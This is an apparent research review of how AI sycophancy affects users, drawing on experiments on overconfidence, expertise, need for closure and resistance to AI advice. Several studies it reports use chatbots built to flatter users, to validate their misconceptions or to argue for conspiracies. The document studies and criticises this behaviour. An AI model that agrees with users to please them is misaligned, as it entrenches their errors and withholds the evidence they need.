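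It is unclear how often users meet a chatbot this sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models, including ones in use in September 2026 such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as the more sycophantic chatbot. The comparison used only first replies, so it does not cover long conversations in which a model gradually gives in.

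Agreeable feedback on people's own work has also shown no clear effect on performance. In a second experiment with GPT-5.4-mini, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write two emails, get feedback from one of their four versions of the model, and revise. People who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic version, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly. An AI model graded the emails, and the writing tasks, such as a complaint about the wrong headphones, may have been too easy for better criticism to matter.

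### Who converged

Conlon and Schwardmann recorded which way people leaned before the chat but not how strongly. Someone 51% sure that a large gift was right clicked the same button as someone 99% sure. They asked about certainty only after the chat. The paper and its appendix don't break down results by initial certainty, education or ability, so they provide no direct evidence about overconfident users.

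Among the 1,029 participants who used AI at least weekly, the baseline chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among the other 481 (p = 0.02). Frequent users were therefore no more easily entrenched than others, and if anything less so.

The researchers suggest that frequent users know how much chatbots agree and allow for it. In their model, that knowledge should help just as much with the more sycophantic chatbot, but there frequent users and other participants converged by almost the same amount, about 0.03 standard deviations. Frequent users may instead give AI advice more weight, as they rated the chats 0.43 standard deviations more useful than other participants did. Extra weight would increase convergence when the advice is moderating and make little difference when the advice hardly moves people. The estimates are too imprecise to choose between these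 explanations.

The distinction matters for overconfident users, who may know that AI flatters yet give its advice little weight. If convergence depends on that weight, their decisions would converge less than other people's.

The existing data could support a rough test of whether people who are generally more certain converged less. Every participant made three or four decisions without a chat and rated their certainty after each, so researchers could average those ratings and compare them with how much each person converged in their other decisions. Earlier chats might have affected some of the ratings, because the tasks came in random order. The test would also measure confidence rather than overconfidence. Each participant faced only two or three objective tasks, and on average did fewer than one of those without a chat, which is far too few to score anyone's accuracy.

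### Demand for agreement

Companies would have a reason to build more agreeable chatbots if people preferred them. After each chat, participants rated the conversation and said whether they wanted the same chatbot again. One of these choices took effect for a randomly chosen 1% of participants. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, a marginally significant difference. Their preference for GPT-5.2 over the older GPT-4o was clearer, at about 5 percentage points.

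These differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that users want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already provide. In Naveed and Fain's study of policy discussions, people likewise rated neither sycophantic version significantly above the baseline for respect, satisfaction or trust. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline. Users may therefore be content with the present level of sycophancy but object if a company reduces it. The accuracy-first version may also have been colder, so its lower rating doesn't prove that people disliked the disagreement itself.

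People could also harm themselves by consulting AI on the decisions where it entrenches them. Before each chat, Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather use AI for that decision or a later one. Participants wanted it more for complex tasks and tasks with correct answers, and less for moral ones. With the baseline chatbot, convergence was 0.20 standard deviations whether or not participants had wanted the chat. A minority of very confident people could still want much more agreement than everyone else, which these averages would not show.

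### Why people got stuck in one study and moderated in the other

The models were similar, so the difference probably lies in what the chatbots provided. In the number game, the chatbot supplied all the new evidence. When someone guesses "up by two" and gets 8-10-12, the reply fits the guess and can't correct it. The baseline chatbot in the decision experiment was biased too, but 38% of its arguments still went against the user's leaning, and it could do sums and supply facts. Convergence was greater in chats where it raised a larger share of opposing arguments, stated more facts, or mentioned a number close to the correct answer. These are only correlations, since users influenced what the chatbot talked about. Chat length was unrelated to convergence, which suggests that extra time to think was not the main cause.

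The studies also made different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths, who had no group that played without AI, showed that evidence chosen to suit the user is worse than unbiased evidence. Conlon and Schwardmann, who had no group that consulted an impartial chatbot, showed that somewhat one-sided advice can be better than none. Both can be true of the same chatbot. Suppose someone estimating a tax bill would be $1,000 off alone, $900 off after talking to an agreeable chatbot, and $600 off after talking to an impartial one. The agreeable chatbot would bring the estimate $100 closer than using no chatbot, but leave it $300 further off than the impartial one would.

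Two groups can also converge while both are wrong, so measuring the gap between them doesn't detect errors they share. Most players of the number game probably made the same kind of mistake, guessing a rule that was too narrow. A chatbot that confirmed those guesses would leave them all wrong without making their beliefs diverge.

Nearly everyone in the number game began far too sure, but two pieces of unbiased evidence were enough to lower their confidence sharply. This is encouraging for overconfident users, although participants had no stake in the rule, and people may defend a business plan or a medical theory much harder. The game also shows how easily an agreeable chatbot can deprive an overconfident user of the evidence that would have changed their mind.

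The decision experiment suggests that ordinary chatbots often provide some of that evidence, but some participants could have become more extreme even though participants converged on average. If a fifth of them had moved 0.2 standard deviations further apart, the average convergence would still have been 0.22 standard deviations if the rest had converged by about 0.32. Overconfident people could be in that fifth or spread evenly across the sample.

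Participants may also have received more balanced advice than they would at home. The researchers provided an opening message that stated the user's leaning mildly, and participants edited it in only 14% of chats, so those who were certain usually began with the same words as those who were wavering. Outside the experiment, someone who was certain might have announced a decision and asked for help defending it, and the chatbot might have offered fewer arguments against it.

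## Prior confidence and misjudged ability as predictors

As of early December 2026, no known experiment had measured people's overconfidence and then randomly assigned them to a more or less agreeable AI. The closest studies either recorded how sure people were before an AI replied, or compared how well people thought they had done with how well they actually did. Several suggest that confident people are harder to persuade when an AI contradicts them, but the studies provide much less evidence about what happens when it agrees.

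### Belief strength before an AI's reply

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, had 304 Americans judge 24 claims each, half factual and half opinions from a Reddit forum. Participants rated each claim on a slider from 0% (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100%, read a pre-written AI reply, and then rated the claim again. They could not leave the slider at 50%, so they had to take a side. The AI was always right on factual claims, and on opinions it supported the participant's side half the time and opposed it the other half.

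The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. They mainly wanted to know how the wording of a reply matters. Detailed replies moved people further than brief ones. Neutral replies moved people 15.6 points on average, compared with 13.2 for very confident replies and 10.6 for hedged ones.

They measured belief change in two ways. Let x be the slider position minus 50, so that its sign shows which side a person is on and its size shows how strong the belief is. Let a be +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. Then

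belief switch = 1 if x changes sign, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = a × (x after − x before).

If someone is 80% sure of a claim and drops to 40% when the AI disputes it, she has switched, and her shift is 40 percentage points. If the AI supports the claim and she rises to 90%, she has not switched, and her shift is 10 points.

| | Effect on belief switch (β, log-odds) | Effect on belief shift (β, points) |
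|---|---|---|
| Stronger initial belief | −0.89 | −3.11 |
| Thinking that the AI agrees | −7.80 | −25.28 |

People with stronger initial beliefs therefore changed sides less often and moved less towards the AI. The coefficient of −0.89 means each step up in belief strength multiplied the odds of switching sides by about 0.4. A step is presumably one standard deviation, because if it were one point on the slider, losing 3.11 points of shift per step would soon exceed the length of the scale.

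The coefficients for agreement don't show that agreement is harmless. Hardly anyone abandons a view because an AI seems to share it, so agreement reduces switching almost by definition. The effect on shift is partly a ceiling effect, since people have less room to move towards an AI that already shares their view.

The ceiling also makes the result for belief strength hard to interpret. People with strong beliefs may move less because they have little room to move further when the AI agrees, or because they resist when it disagrees. Wu and colleagues' model does not separate these explanations because it estimates a single effect of belief strength across both cases, with no interaction between belief strength and agreement.

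It seems unlikely that confident people resisted the AI because they failed to notice that it disagreed with them. Participants misread which side the AI was on in 9.8% of trials, but those with stronger initial beliefs made this mistake less often.

### People who overrate their own performance

A strong belief may be justified, so belief strength is not the same as overconfidence. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, measured overconfidence more directly by comparing people's estimates of their own scores with their actual scores. Their 249 participants answered multiple-choice logic questions, saw an AI system's answer to each, and could then change their own. The system was a simple advice system rather than a chatbot, and the researchers set it to be right on four questions out of six. After six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly.

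| Estimate of own score | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Accepted correct advice after a mistake | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 50% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 53% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 32% | 27% | 27% |

People who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged themselves accurately. He et al. conclude that overestimating themselves leads people to rely too little on AI.

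However, participants estimated their scores on the same six questions after seeing the advice. Suppose two people each get three questions right on their own, and the AI then correctly disputes one of each person's mistakes. One accepts the correction and scores four, while the other refuses and scores three. If both guess that they scored four, only the person who refused counts as overestimating. Refusing good advice can therefore create the overestimation that is supposed to explain the refusal.

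The last column of the table supports this reading. When the AI was wrong, overestimators kept their correct answers least often, although they should have done so most often if they simply trusted themselves too much. Their rate did not differ significantly from that of the accurate group, however, and each person faced only two misleading answers. People who give up a correct answer also lose a point, which makes an overestimate more likely. The groups seem to differ at least as much in how well they did as in how highly they thought of themselves.

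Later studies avoided some of these problems. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recorded people's confidence in their initial answers before they saw the AI's. In the 206 cases where the two answers differed, each extra point on a five-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58, so the odds at a confidence of 4 were about a third of those at 2. The analysis adjusted for whether the person and the AI were right, so differences in accuracy are unlikely to explain this. But the data came from only 27 people, and the researchers planned the analysis after the experiment. The analysis also doesn't separate differences between people from differences between questions. The same person may keep the answers she is sure of and drop the others without being overconfident in general.

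*To Err Is AI!* (2024), a later study of reliance on AI advice, raises the possibility that people also reject advice because they underrate the AI. A person who judges her own ability accurately but underrates the AI will ignore its advice just as an overconfident person would. Researchers therefore need to ask people to estimate the AI's accuracy as well as their own.

In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants wrote plans, some of them with suggestions from generative AI. A quarter of the plans written with suggestions were more than 80% similar to what the AI had proposed. Participants who relied on the AI more gained more self-confidence. Initially confident people were also more confident afterwards, but initial confidence did not detectably change the link between reliance and gains in confidence (p = .719 for the interaction).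 This is weak evidence that confident and unconfident people are equally susceptible, partly because participants chose how much to rely on the AI.

### Overestimation after using AI

Other studies measured overconfidence only after people had used AI, which makes it an outcome rather than a predictor. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 law-school admission problems with ChatGPT running GPT-4o. On average, they answered 13.0 problems correctly but believed they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample of 3,543 people who worked without AI averaged 9.5 correct answers.

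Much of this overestimate may have come from overrating ChatGPT. Participants guessed that it would solve 17.7 of the problems alone, but it averaged 13.7 over 100 runs. Someone modest about her own ability could have copied its answers and still overestimated her score by four points. Participants thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI.

Fernandes and colleagues also report that people with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately, but this was true of only one of the three kinds of literacy they measured. Overestimation correlated at 0.21 with technical understanding of AI, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. Its correlations with the ability to appraise AI critically (0.10) and to use it in practice (0.05) were not significant. Participants rated their own literacy, so people who overrate themselves in general may also have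 overstated their technical knowledge. The correlation can't show whether knowing about AI makes people overconfident or who would be most affected by an AI's agreement.

Using AI does not always make people overestimate themselves, either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people in five groups predicted their scores on a later six-question test. Those who had practiced without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions on average, and those who had practiced with an ordinary AI assistant underestimated theirs by 0.53. The differences between the groups were not significant. These results may differ from those of Fernandes and colleagues because predicting a future score is a different task from judging work already done with AI.

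### Corrections aimed at conspiracy believers

If overconfident people dismiss an AI that contradicts them, conspiracy believers should be particularly hard to correct. In *Overconfidently Conspiratorial*, Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand (2025) studied 4,181 US adults across eight studies and found that believers consistently overestimated how well they had done on cognitive tests. The link between conspiracy belief and overconfidence remained after the researchers adjusted for analytic thinking, narcissism and the need to feel unique. According to the abstract, it also remained after they adjusted for actual performance, so low scores alone do not explain it. Believers also overestimated more than fourfold how much other people agreed with them. None of the studies involved AI, and PsyPost's *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities* notes that recruiting participants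 online may have missed the most committed believers.

AI models have nevertheless changed such people's minds. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports experiments in which 2,190 believers described a conspiracy theory they held and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against the theory for three rounds or discussed something unrelated. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 16.8 points more after the arguments than after the unrelated chat in the first study, and 12.3 points more in the second. The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted participants from the first study again two months later.

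The researchers also tested whether firm believers responded less. The effect varied with initial belief along a U-shaped curve, but this explained only an additional 0.2% of the variation in results. Debunking worked less well on people who considered the theory important to their worldview, but even among those who rated it most important, belief fell 5.8 points more than with the unrelated chat. When the researchers tested many traits together, only trust in generative AI and trust in institutions consistently made a difference, and more trusting people changed their beliefs more.

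*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments on theories that were only days old. The researchers recruited 472 people after the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and 1,042 after the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Debunking lowered belief by about 7 points in both experiments. Initial belief made no significant difference in the Trump experiment (p = .66). In the Kirk experiment, for which the researchers had preregistered the test, firmer believers changed somewhat more (p = .035). Someone who started at 90 fell about 3 points further than someone who started at 70. This may be because firmer believers had more room to fall.

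People who are sure of a claim can therefore still be corrected. But the debunking experiments measured certainty about a theory rather than overconfidence, and conspiracy believers are overconfident only on average. The overconfident believers may have been the ones whose beliefs didn't change.

The contrast with He and colleagues' results may also be due to what the AI provided. Their advice system gave an answer and, for half of the participants, highlighted key words from the question, while GPT-4 Turbo gave evidence tailored to each person's reasons. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people and eight versions of the debunking dialogue, found that the effect persisted through most changes to the format. Costello, Rabb and colleagues identify facts and evidence as the key element. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the dialogue worked even when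 people thought the AI was human. Overconfident people may find it easier to dismiss an AI's opinion than a fact they had not considered.

### An asymmetry between agreement and disagreement

These results suggest that people who overrate their own judgment have a reason to discount what an AI says when it disagrees with them, but not when it agrees. Overconfidence would then make them less likely to follow bad advice or accept correction, but would not protect them from sycophancy. This is an inference, and researchers have tested only parts of it.

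In an invented example of what the hypothesis implies, three users are each 75% sure of a claim. If a user gives every reply full weight, an agreeing reply multiplies their odds by 3 and a disagreeing one divides them by 3. A reply given a quarter of that weight multiplies or divides the odds by only 3^¼, or about 1.3.

| Final confidence after | Six disagreeing replies | Three of each | Six agreeing replies |
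|---|---|---|---|
| User who takes every reply at face value | under 1% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| User who gives a quarter of the weight to disagreement only | 37% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| User who gives a quarter of the weight to every reply | 37% | 75% | 94% |

Six agreeing replies leave both the selective user and the user who takes everything at face value almost certain, so the asymmetry doesn't make the selective user more responsive to agreement. She is worse off because disagreement does little to lower her confidence, so even a perfectly balanced chatbot raises it to 97%.

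After six disagreeing replies, the selective user and the user who discounts every reply are both at 37%. Studies like He and colleagues', which measure how people respond when the AI contradicts them, therefore can't distinguish between these two kinds of user.

Evidence is mixed on whether people in general give more weight to agreement than to disagreement. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), people diagnosed symptoms with a voice assistant. Their confidence rose by 0.96 scale points when the assistant agreed and fell by only 0.09 when it disagreed, which the paper attributes to confirmation bias. But participants also changed their diagnoses much more after disagreement. If they rated their confidence in their final diagnosis, some of those who heard disagreement were reporting confidence in the assistant's answer, which they had adopted. Average confidence could then stay level even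 though many people had accepted the correction.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the opposite pattern in about 60,000 judgments of whether something in an image was over or under 21, presumably a person's age. Once people put the chance of "over 21" above roughly 62%, an AI verdict of "over 21" barely changed their estimate, while a contradicting verdict changed it more. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because someone at 62% still has room to rise. The AI's agreement may have added no new information because it came without arguments. Chatbots usually give reasons when they agree, though, and those could raise confidence more.

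Among people who are undecided, there is no clear difference between how much AI can raise belief and how much it can lower it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points or lowered it by 12.1. The standard version raised it by 11.9 or lowered it by 12.9. The difference between the increase and the decrease was not significant for either version.

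Participants also rated the two sides about equally unbiased. By contrast, people who discussed issues like gun control in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw disagreeing chatbots as highly biased. People may therefore discount disagreement only if they already have a view to defend. The two sets of experiments differed in topics and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In the first of these experiments, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. So a belief that an AI has just built up can be easy to undo. But these people had been unsure a few minutes earlier. Someone who had confidently held the belief for years might treat the AI's support as confirmation and the correction as a mistake.

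No study has tested the most important part of the hypothesis, that overconfident people give full weight to agreement. Data from Wu and colleagues' experiment could provide a first test. Each participant rated 12 factual claims before seeing the AI's replies, so researchers could score each person's overprecision by comparing their confidence with their accuracy. They could then compare how the same person responded to supportive and opposing replies about opinions. If the hypothesis is right, overprecise people should shift their opinions as much as others after support and less after opposition, once the analysis accounts for how much room each person had to shift.

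Twelve claims would give only a rough score. The published sample also leaves out ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right, and some of these may have been among the most overconfident participants. Because the AI was always right about facts, anyone who stubbornly ignored it would have been more likely to fall below that cutoff.

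## Expertise, need for closure and thinking style

Overconfidence is only one possible reason some users are more vulnerable to agreeable AI than others. A user may know too little to recognize a mistake, or mainly want the question settled. Researchers have studied both possibilities, along with people's willingness to think hard, but usually with an AI that gave wrong advice rather than one that agreed with the user.

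### Novices with a sycophantic assistant

One experiment varied how much a chatbot agreed with people who knew little about the subject. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, had 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning repair two small programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wines. Each program contained four planted errors. Every student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, with 10 to 15 minutes for each.

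Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model inferred what the student seemed to believe and listed any misconceptions. The highly sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate them. The other chatbot received the same list without further instructions, which was enough to make it correct the student more often. In earlier tests on neutral questions, the two chatbots did not differ significantly in accuracy.

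Before and after each chat, students rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Bo and colleagues then reversed the signs of the ratings for false statements, so that a positive number always meant a correct belief. A student who was fairly sure of something false might score −60.

Students' average scores rose significantly with the less sycophantic chatbot, both overall and on statements they had initially got wrong. Neither average changed significantly with the highly sycophantic one. Bo and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can reinforce misconceptions, but their results show only that the mistakes persisted, not that students became surer of them. In Batista and Griffiths' number game, agreement similarly preserved much more overconfidence than it created.

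The students also did worse work with the highly sycophantic chatbot. They relied on both chatbots about equally often and brought a similar number of misconceptions to each, but they spent more of their time following bad advice when they used the highly sycophantic one. One student asked about an irrelevant fix, received code for it, and spent several rounds trying to make the code run. On average, students closed 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a fully repaired one when they used the less sycophantic chatbot. They closed 5% when they used the highly sycophantic one, which was not significantly different from no improvement.

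Only seven of the 24 noticed a difference between the chatbots that had to do with sycophancy. Some of the others thought they had just asked one chatbot worse questions.

These effects are probably larger than in ordinary use. An ordinary chatbot doesn't receive a list of the user's misconceptions, so it would correct fewer of them than the less sycophantic chatbot did. The researchers also told students to start from their own hypotheses, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with.

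Bo and colleagues also came close to testing overconfidence. Before the experiment, students answered five questions about machine learning and said how confident they were in each answer. The researchers used these answers and confidence ratings to calculate a Brier score, which ranges from 0 for someone who is always certain and right to 2 for someone who is always certain and wrong. But hesitant students with correct answers also get worse scores, so the Brier score doesn't isolate overconfidence. The researchers used it only to adjust their averages and didn't test whether sycophancy had a larger effect on students with worse scores. The original answers would allow a score for confidence minus accuracy, but a test with 24 students and five questions could detect only a very large difference.

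Bo and colleagues tested whether sycophancy affected frequent chatbot users less. It lowered final scores by about 22 points among less frequent users and by about 4 among frequent ones. They suggest that frequent users have learned to check what chatbots tell them. However, their statistical model has no separate term for frequency of use, so if frequent users did better with both chatbots, part of that general advantage could appear as resistance to sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann, with a far larger sample, found no such advantage for frequent users with their more sycophantic chatbot.

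Since all the students were novices, the experiment can't show whether experts would have fared better. They probably would have, if only because they would have held fewer misconceptions for the chatbot to endorse. If a novice has six mistaken beliefs about a program and an expert has one, a sycophantic chatbot that corrects none of them leaves the novice with more errors, even though its agreement has the same effect on each belief. Expertise would then reduce the total harm without making anyone less susceptible. To test susceptibility, researchers would have to compare novices and experts on mistakes that both groups make.

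### Experts and wrong advice

Most direct comparisons of experts and novices come from medicine. A well-known example is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

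| Experience | Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists almost in half, even though they had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures to everyday practice because the study used no real AI system.

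The experiment also had no readings without suggestions, so correct suggestions may have widened each gap by raising accuracy. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoided this problem by having nine doctors read 20 brain scans both with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of readings that called the scan unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced doctors and from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced ones. It stayed at 63% among very experienced doctors. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

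*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) also found a large difference between less and more experienced users. The experiment gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented cases with estimates of cancer risk, some deliberately wrong. ChatGPT-4 Turbo generated both the cases and the estimates. Early-stage residents made correct treatment decisions 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, who had completed a breast imaging rotation, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

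Advanced residents were also better at telling the AI's good estimates from its bad ones. On a five-point scale, their median confidence was 5 in correct estimates and 1 in wrong ones, compared with 4 and 3 among early-stage residents. They may have examined each estimate carefully, or they may have formed their own opinion and trusted the AI when it matched. Both habits work well for a doctor who is usually right, but the second would lead a doctor who had misread a case to trust an AI more when it made the same mistake.

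Skepticism can also make experts less accurate. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with novices on tutoring decisions. Novices followed the AI's wrong suggestions more often, but they were more accurate overall because the AI was usually right and the experienced tutors sometimes ignored it.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports a similar trade-off when comparing non-experts judging art with professionals diagnosing skin conditions. Misleading AI lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points among the non-experts and 7 among the professionals. The professionals kept correct answers more often when the AI was wrong (85% vs. 67%), but switched to the AI's correct answers less often (10% vs. 31%). The two groups did different tasks, so expertise may not explain these differences.

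### Being misled and being agreed with

Resistance to wrong advice may not protect people from sycophancy. If a radiologist correctly judges that a scan looks suspicious and an AI calls it harmless, she avoids the error by trusting her own judgment. But if she wrongly judges the scan harmless and the AI agrees, trusting her own judgment can't help her, and the AI's agreement gives her one less reason to look again.

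Experts may also be more skeptical of disagreement than of agreement. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes earlier research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. This finding resembles the hypothesis that overconfident people discount an AI's disagreement but accept its agreement.

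The medical experiments can't test this, partly because some of them mix the two situations. Dusunceli Atman's residents saw the AI's estimate along with the case, so nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Some early-stage residents who gave the AI's wrong answer may have abandoned a correct impression, while others may have had a wrong one that the AI confirmed.

In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence, before discussing five of the questions with an adviser. The adviser argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong. It was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

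Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were more accurate and more confident on questions about it, but they were no harder to persuade. This is weak evidence about real experts, because the first three experiments used undergraduates and only 3% of all self-ratings were "advanced". But it suggests that people who know somewhat more than others, or think they do, have little protection against persuasion.

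The same experiments help separate confidence from knowledge. When the AI disagreed with them, more confident people were generally harder to persuade, but the size of this effect depended on whether they were right.

| First answer | Persuaded if 50% confident | Persuaded if 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right, so the AI argued for a falsehood | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, so the AI argued for the truth | 83% | 77% |

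These figures are estimates from a statistical model, and the decline in the bottom row was not significant. People who were 90% sure of a wrong answer still accepted the correction about three-quarters of the time. Those who were equally sure of a right answer may have resisted more because they had real knowledge to argue with, or because the arguments they heard were for a false answer and so less convincing. Either way, being overconfident about a quiz question did not make people very hard to correct, though they had little at stake and no money depended on their answers.

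Jones and colleagues also had the AI agree with people in some rounds. In the third experiment, people's confidence in an answer fell by an average of 8 points after a conversation in which the AI had argued for it. Agreement probably didn't make them doubt themselves, because the researchers had selected the answers people were surest of, averaging 87% confidence, so second ratings would tend to be lower anyway. Jones and colleagues don't report whether expertise or any other trait changed how people responded to agreement.

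### Seizing and freezing

Someone can know a subject well and still dislike leaving a question open. Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, divide the effects of this need for closure into two tendencies. Urgency makes people want an answer as soon as possible, so they seize on early information. Permanence makes them want to keep the answer they have, so they freeze on it and resist reopening the question.

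The two tendencies affect persuasion in opposite ways. In experiments that Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem published in 1993, people with a high need for closure were easier to persuade when they had no prior basis for an opinion and harder to persuade when they did. If researchers don't account for prior opinions, the two effects could cancel out, and need for closure would appear to make no difference.

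The theory suggests that the effect of a chatbot's agreement should depend on how settled the user's opinion is. A user with no opinion may seize on whatever the chatbot says first, but this isn't sycophancy, because she has no view for it to agree with. If she has a tentative opinion, agreement lets her settle the matter quickly. If she is already certain, she has frozen on her answer and agreement can add little, although she may dismiss a chatbot that disagrees. Need for closure should therefore increase the effect of agreement most among people who are unsure, whereas overconfidence usually concerns people who are already too sure.

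The two traits could also reinforce each other. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites older research in which people with a high need for closure looked for less information when they were already confident. Someone with both traits might end a conversation as soon as the chatbot agrees, before any contrary evidence comes up. Her confidence rating might barely change, so to detect the effect, researchers would have to count her follow-up questions or test how she responds to a later correction.

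Kruglanski and Webster treat need for closure as a temporary state as well as a lasting trait, and circumstances such as time pressure can produce it. Researchers could therefore test its effect by randomly assigning people to an agreeable or a comparison chatbot and to a tight or a generous deadline. If agreement had a larger effect under the tight deadline, the deadline must have caused the difference. But a tight deadline also leaves people less time to read and think, so researchers would need to raise need for closure in a second way to rule out lack of time as the explanation.

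### Need for closure in an AI experiment

Nahar and colleagues' experiment is the best available test of need for closure with AI, although it concerned an AI that sometimes refused to answer. In February 2026, 599 Americans completed a six-item questionnaire on need for closure, then read answers to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the answers in advance, with about half of them false by design. The AI refused to answer none, two or four of the questions, depending on the participant's group.

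Participants rated the accuracy of each answer on a five-point scale. Those with a low need for closure, one standard deviation below the mean, rated true answers 0.93 points higher than false ones. The gap was 0.82 at the mean and 0.72 at one standard deviation above it. People with a high need for closure could still tell true answers from false ones, but their gap was nearly a quarter smaller than that of people with a low need.

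The gap may be narrower because people with a high need for closure believed false answers more, or because they doubted true answers more. They may also have known less about the subjects, and the analysis did not adjust for knowledge. Only believing false answers more would make them easier to mislead in the way that matters for sycophancy.

High scorers also rated the AI that always answered 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale than the AIs that sometimes refused. The difference was not significant at average and low levels of need for closure. Each participant used only one system, so the ratings being compared come from different groups of people. High scorers did not dislike individual refusals more than other people did. Participants in general were much less satisfied with a refusal than with an answer, even a false one.

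None of this shows that need for closure makes people more vulnerable to agreement. Nahar and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before showing the answers, so the AI could not agree or disagree with them. They also did not measure changes in belief. The results are consistent with people seizing on a definite answer, but the study did not test freezing, which is more relevant to a user who already has a view.

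A high need for closure might lead some people to avoid AI. *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, a study of attitudes to ChatGPT, cites earlier research linking this need to more negative attitudes towards AI. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, approval had a larger effect on people with positive attitudes to AI. People with a high need for closure might therefore trust a chatbot's agreement less than others do, but be more eager for the certainty it offers.

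### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. It differs from need for closure, since someone can enjoy working through a hard problem and still want a definite answer. Jones and colleagues measured it in their first three experiments as one of ten subscales in a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, and it was the best predictor of resistance. For each standard deviation higher that people scored, the AI's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower and their confidence moved 3.6 points less towards the AI's answer. After correction for testing ten subscales, only the result for confidence remained significant, and the result for success narrowly missed (p = .054).

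The researchers suggest that people who dislike effortful thinking were less willing to work through the AI's long, fluent arguments. Need for cognition, unlike self-rated expertise, predicted resistance, so willingness to examine an argument may matter more than a modest amount of prior knowledge. But the effect was small, given that the AI persuaded people in most of the conversations where it disagreed with them.

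Greater resistance wasn't always an advantage either, because the AI argued for the right answer in some rounds and the wrong one in others. Jones and colleagues adjusted for this but did not report whether people with a high need for cognition resisted falsehoods more than truths. If they resisted both equally, they were harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

Other research suggests that these people can be more open to advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a paper on dermatologists, cites one study in which people inclined to analytical thinking were more likely to change a decision after using an algorithm, and another in which people with a high need for cognition relied more on expert advice. These findings would fit with Jones and colleagues' if thinking hard makes people accept good arguments and reject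 bad ones. To check this, researchers would have to analyze responses to good and bad advice separately.

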